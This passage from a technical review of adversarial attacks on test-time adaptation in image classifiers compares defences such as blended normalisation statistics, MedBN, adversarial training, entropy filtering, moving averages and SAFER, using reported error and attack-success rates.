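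Many pseudo-labelling methods train on randomly altered copies of each image. If an image has a wrong label, training on its copies extends the mistake to similar images. The boundary of the wrong class moves further into the correct one, which gives the attacker more misclassified images to resubmit. In the worst case, the model stops predicting the correct class altogether.

Hoang and colleagues first simulated this process with a simple two-class model. The model collapsed, giving almost every input the same label, only when the attacker chose misclassified examples and the method trained on altered copies. Without the copies, the attacker's choice of examples still moved the boundary between the classes but did not collapse the model completely.

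They then tested RIP on real adaptation methods, using images with impulse noise and ten different victim classes. These are error rates averaged over all classes and over the 500 rounds:

| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack → RIP | CIFAR-100-C, no attack → RIP | ImageNet-C, no attack → RIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 31.1% → 34.2% | 42.6% → 43.8% | 75.2% → 75.9% |
| EATA | 29.5% → 34.9% | 29.3% → 42.5% | 75.7% → 75.7% |
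| ROID | 28.4% → 37.2% | 28.9% → 47.3% | 70.6% → 75.4% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% → 58.7% | 37.5% → 53.5% | 81.1% → 82.4% |

ROID's accuracy barely changed under the RTTDP attacks on CIFAR-10-C with a budget of 77 levels, but it fell by about 9 percentage points under RIP, which changes no pixels. A method can therefore resist large perturbations and still be vulnerable to unaltered images. The two tests used different streams and attacker shares, so they do not show that RIP is the stronger attack in general.

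Hoang and colleagues say that RIP can succeed only against methods that use random alterations. This is hard to reconcile with their own results for EATA, which does not train on altered copies but whose error rate on CIFAR-100-C rose by 13 points.

Neither inspecting individual pictures nor using a detector trained to find perturbations would stop RIP, because every picture is genuine. An operator could look for repeated submissions, since the attack sends the same kind of picture over and over and occupies the stream for a long time, but some of those submissions might be innocent. Hoang and colleagues note that ordinary users could cause the same damage by accident. A user who keeps resubmitting a picture because the label is wrong would be one example.

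## Defences against bounded malicious images

Checking individual images cannot stop every attack, so most defences change the adaptation itself. They change the statistics it computes, the network it starts from, or the way it uses images and updates. Researchers have tested most of these defences against attacks with no pixel budget, which are in principle at least as strong as bounded ones.

### Mixing in the training statistics

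Malicious images cannot alter the statistics that a network stored during training. Wu and colleagues therefore blend the stored mean and variance, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, with those of the test batch, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$:

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_s+(1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2=\tau\sigma_s^2+(1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight given to the training statistics. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives TeBN, and $\tau = 1$ gives a conventional network, where other images in the batch cannot affect an image's prediction. One sentence in the paper swaps these two values, but the formula and the results agree with each other.

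Wu and colleagues recommend $\tau=0.6$. In the earlier example, fog moved a channel from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 3 and standard deviation 2. With $\tau=0.6$, the blended mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is √2.2, or about 1.48, so an activation of 5 becomes about 2.6. TeBN would bring it to 1, so the blend removes a little over half of the distortion.

That partial correction reduces accuracy on benign corrupted images little, if at all. On ImageNet-C, accuracy starts to fall only when the training share exceeds 0.6. In a wider search, accuracy was highest at a share of about 0.5, usually around 2 points above TeBN, and fell steeply beyond 0.7.

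Blending gives limited protection because 40% of any shift in the batch mean remains. Twenty malicious images move the mean about as far as eight would under TeBN. On ImageNet-C, DIA succeeded in most trials with that few images, so blending alone probably leaves an ordinary network exposed. On the CIFAR benchmarks, blending lowered the success rate of attacks with 40 malicious images by about 30 percentage points.

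Wu and colleagues also use the training statistics alone in the last few normalisation layers, where the attack shifts the batch statistics most. Using them in the last 8 of ResNet-50's 53 normalisation layers, with the blend in the others, cut the attack's success rate with 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C by about 40 points. Using them in the last 16 layers lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The best combination of settings cut the success rate by about 50 points, but the attack still succeeded in roughly half of the trials. With 40 malicious images, the reduction was only about 20 points. Wu and colleagues state no pixel budget for these tests, and their standard attack has none. They also note that an operator must choose both settings without knowing what the corrupted images will be like.

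In *MedBN* (2024), Park, Hwang and colleagues tested the combined defence at severity 5, again without a budget. The defence reduced the targeted attack's success rate from 84% to 34% on CIFAR-10-C and from 98% to 32% on ImageNet-C. It was much less effective against the indiscriminate attack, reducing the error rate on benign ImageNet-C images only from 81.5% to 77.3%.

### A median in place of the mean

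Park and colleagues' own defence, MedBN, keeps using the test batch but replaces each channel's mean with its median:

$$\eta_c=\text{median}(x^{(c)}), \qquad \rho_c^2=\text{mean}\big((x^{(c)}-\eta_c)^2\big)$$

Both run over all images and locations, and $\eta_c$ and $\rho_c^2$ replace the batch mean and variance. The method needs no retraining and works with any adaptation method that recomputes these statistics.

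Suppose that seven benign activations have the values 1 to 7, and an attacker adds others:

| Malicious activations | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0 | 4 |
| two at 100 | 25.3 | 5 |
| two at 8 | 4.9 | 5 |
| four at 8 | 5.5 | 6 |

The two extreme values shift the mean greatly but move the median by only one position. Two values of 8 move the median just as far, because it depends on how many values lie on each side, not how far away they are. With four values of 8, the median moves further than the mean. A median therefore removes the attacker's benefit from making activations extreme, but protects less against many moderate ones.

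Park and colleagues prove in general that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount, whereas the shift in a median stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. The bound can be loose. The second column of the next table assumes that benign activations follow a normal distribution and that every malicious activation lies above them. The attack success rates come from Park and colleagues' tests of the unbounded targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C.

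| Malicious share of the batch | Largest shift of the median, in standard deviations | Success against TeBN | Success against MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

The main results are for corruption severity 5 and batches of 200 images, of which 40 are malicious on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C. Each cell gives the figure for TeBN with the ordinary mean, then with MedBN.

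| Benchmark | Targeted attack, success | Indiscriminate attack, error rate | No attack, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 83.9% → 19.2% | 31.0% → 22.3% | 14.9% → 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 91.8% → 2.8% | 59.8% → 48.6% | 40.1% → 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 97.8% → 0.4% | 81.5% → 69.7% | 66.6% → 69.6% |

MedBN lowers accuracy by less than 1 point on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about 3 points on ImageNet-C, where it leaves the indiscriminate attack with almost no effect. Very small batches weaken the defence. When a fifth of the batch was malicious, the targeted attack's success rate on CIFAR-100-C rose from 2.8% in batches of 200 to 12.7% in batches of 16.

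Although Park and colleagues call the added noise imperceptible, these tests let the attacker change pixels without limit. The exception is the earlier comparison on CIFAR-10-C, from an appendix to *MedBN* (2024), which limited changes to 8/255. That limit weakened the attack by 26 points against TeBN but by only 3 points against MedBN, from 19.2% to 16.1%. This fits the small example, since a limit mainly prevents the attacker from producing extreme activations, which help little against a median.

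MedBN still averages the squared deviations, so extreme activations can inflate its estimate of the spread. Park and colleagues also tried taking the median of the absolute deviations, but this brought a small gain in safety and a large loss of accuracy. The success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C fell to 2.9%, while the error rate without an attack rose from 15.2% to 18.4% on CIFAR-10-C and from 69.6% to 85.1% on ImageNet-C.

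Later results are less favourable. Nguyen and Nguyen found in 2026 that their trigger attack, with a budget of 16/255, succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. They argue that the median hides the gradient from an attacker who runs PGD through MedBN, because a small change to any activation other than the median leaves the median unchanged. Park and colleagues attacked MedBN this way, whereas Nguyen and Nguyen computed their images on the original network. The low success rates from 2024 may therefore partly reflect a poor search for malicious images.

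The attacker's share of the batch could also explain much of the difference. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker controls half of the batch in the main tests, the share at which the median's guarantee ends. Their victims' images also carry a trigger, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the 2024 figures. Testing the newer attack with 10% or 20% of the batch would help separate these explanations.

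### Adversarially trained base models

An operator can also start from an adversarially trained network, which has been trained on perturbed images. Wu and colleagues reasoned that those images also shift the normalisation statistics, so a network trained on them should tolerate such shifts better.

Adversarial training weakened the attack on two ResNet-50 networks tested on ImageNet-C with TeBN. With 8 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack's success rate was about 80 percentage points lower than against the ordinary network, but with 32 (16% of the batch) it still exceeded 70%. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate with 32 malicious images by about 60 and 70 points respectively. Adversarial training therefore increases the number of malicious images an attacker needs, but the attack still succeeds when they make up a large enough share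 of the batch.

These tests also appear to have set no limit on how much the attacker could change each pixel. Adversarial training prepares a network for small perturbations, so it may protect better against an attacker limited to 8/255 than it did in these tests, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

Whether robust networks lose accuracy on benign corrupted images depends on the benchmark. On ImageNet-C, they were about 10 points less accurate than the ordinary network without adaptation, but with adaptation they matched it on average and were about 10 points more accurate at severity 5. On CIFAR-10-C, one robust network beat the ordinary one by about 5 points after adaptation. On CIFAR-100-C, the robust networks remained less accurate, although with adaptation they outperformed an ordinary network that did not adapt.

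Combining defences helps. With blended statistics at $\tau=0.6$, 20 malicious images succeeded against a robust network in only about 20% of trials on ImageNet-C.

### Filtering images and averaging over time

ETA, EATA and SAR already exclude high-entropy images from the parameter update. SoTTA (2023), designed for streams that contain irrelevant images, filters by confidence instead, excluding images whose most likely class has a low probability.

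These filters remove images with uncertain predictions, but the predictions for malicious images can be confident. Park and colleagues plotted the entropy of unbounded malicious images on CIFAR-10-C and found that it clustered at low values. The malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of the images left afterwards. Nguyen and Nguyen found that their malicious images, with perturbations limited to 16/255, also had lower entropy than benign ones, so an entropy filter kept them. On CIFAR-10-C with the wave trigger, their attack succeeded at least as often against EATA and SAR as against TENT, which has no filter.

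SAR and SoTTA also steer the network towards parameter values where small changes do little harm, to protect it from images with unusually large gradients. Park and colleagues found that malicious images have small gradients, so this precaution does not protect against them either.

SoTTA nevertheless resists the attack well. It combines its filter with a moving average of the normalisation statistics, which starts from the training values:

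$$\hat\mu_t=a\,\hat\mu_{t-1}+(1-a)\,\mu_t$$

The variance follows the same rule. Park and colleagues tested this average on its own with $a=0.8$, so that each new batch supplies a fifth of the statistics. The table compares the success of the unbounded targeted attack:

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 72.4% | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| ETA | 75.1% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
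| SAR | 77.4% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| SoTTA | 21.5% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Moving average alone | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |

The moving average alone does about as well as SoTTA, so it probably provides most of SoTTA's protection, with image selection adding very little. Adding MedBN to SoTTA lowered the attack's success rate further, to 7.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 0.8% on ImageNet-C.

A moving average reacts slowly when the corruption changes. Park and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a larger $a$ limits the attacker but also limits adaptation. The moving average also carries damage from one batch to the next. When malicious images appeared in every batch instead of one, the error rate under the indiscriminate attack with the moving average rose from 21.7% to 28.8% on CIFAR-10-C. Accumulated damage may not explain all of this increase, because the rate also rose from 31.0% to 35.3% for TeBN,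 which carries nothing over between batches.

CoTTA applies the same averaging to the network's weights. If each update contributed 1% to the average, one harmful update would barely matter, but 100 updates in the same direction would make up about 63% of the averaged weights. Averaging therefore works best against attacks that are brief or whose effects cancel out.

CoTTA withstood the RTTDP attacks well on CIFAR-10-C but less well on ImageNet-C. Filtering and weight averaging need not reduce accuracy, since both EATA and CoTTA had lower error rates than TENT in the CIFAR-10-C tests without an attack.

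### Pooling predictions from altered copies

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, June 2026) introduced SAFER, which makes four randomly altered copies of every image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast. It also applies a blur or another filter to each copy to remove fine detail, because small perturbations often consist of fine detail.

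The network processes the original and the copies, and SAFER measures how well each version $v$ agrees with the others:

$$r_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\tilde z^{(v)}_{b,k}\,\tilde z^{(u)}_{b,k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of altered copies, $B$ is the number of images in the batch, and $\tilde z$ is the network's $d$ features, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. SAFER sets negative scores to zero, discards the version with the lowest score and weights the remaining predictions in proportion to their scores. If the original image scores 0.1 and the copies score 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.25, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25. TENT or another adaptation method then learns from the pooled prediction.

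The tests used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches instead of corrupted images. The attacker computed perturbations of up to 8/255 on a separate network, without access to the deployed one. The next table gives TENT's accuracy averaged over the four picture styles in PACS, one of three test datasets.

| Defence | No images attacked | Half attacked | All attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
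| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

JPEG compression alone provides most of the benefit with a fraction of the computation. SAFER runs five versions of each image through the network, so it needs about five times as much computation. Without an attack, it loses less than 1 point of accuracy on PACS, but about 5 points on some parts of OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. How much accuracy it loses on benign corrupted images is unknown.

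These figures include attacked images as well as benign ones, so they do not measure how much malicious images harm the benign ones. Without a defence, the results with no images attacked and with all images attacked average 56.6%, close to the 53.1% measured with half attacked. Most of the loss therefore seems to fall on the attacked images. MedBN did not help in this setting. On paintings, with every image attacked, TENT's accuracy was 4.6% with MedBN and 5.0% without it, as one would expect when the batch has no benign majority.

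An adversarially trained network without adaptation labelled about 47% of the paintings correctly with or without an attack, whereas an ordinary network labelled 79% correctly when there was no attack.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can do well because the attacker did not plan for it. Park and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of each defence, including the blended statistics and MedBN. They also tried an attack that keeps the median of the malicious activations close to that of the benign ones. It succeeded 7.5% of the time against TENT with MedBN, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack. The extra requirement also weakened the attack against ordinary batch normalisation, so this version was an easier test and Nguyen and Nguyen's result is more informative.

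Wu and colleagues tested adversarial training against an attacker who knows the network's weights. Entropy filters fail even against attacks that were not designed to evade them, because the network already classifies the malicious images with confidence. Weight averaging considerably reduced the success of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, but they restored a good part of it with a simple change to the malicious images, without optimising the attack against the averaging.

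SAFER remained effective when Koziak and Guo replaced PGD with the stronger AutoAttack on the separate network. But an attacker who accounted for the random alterations reduced its accuracy most of the way to that of unprotected TENT. Simply averaging the copies failed about as badly as SAFER's weighting, so Koziak and Guo attribute the weakness to the random alterations themselves.
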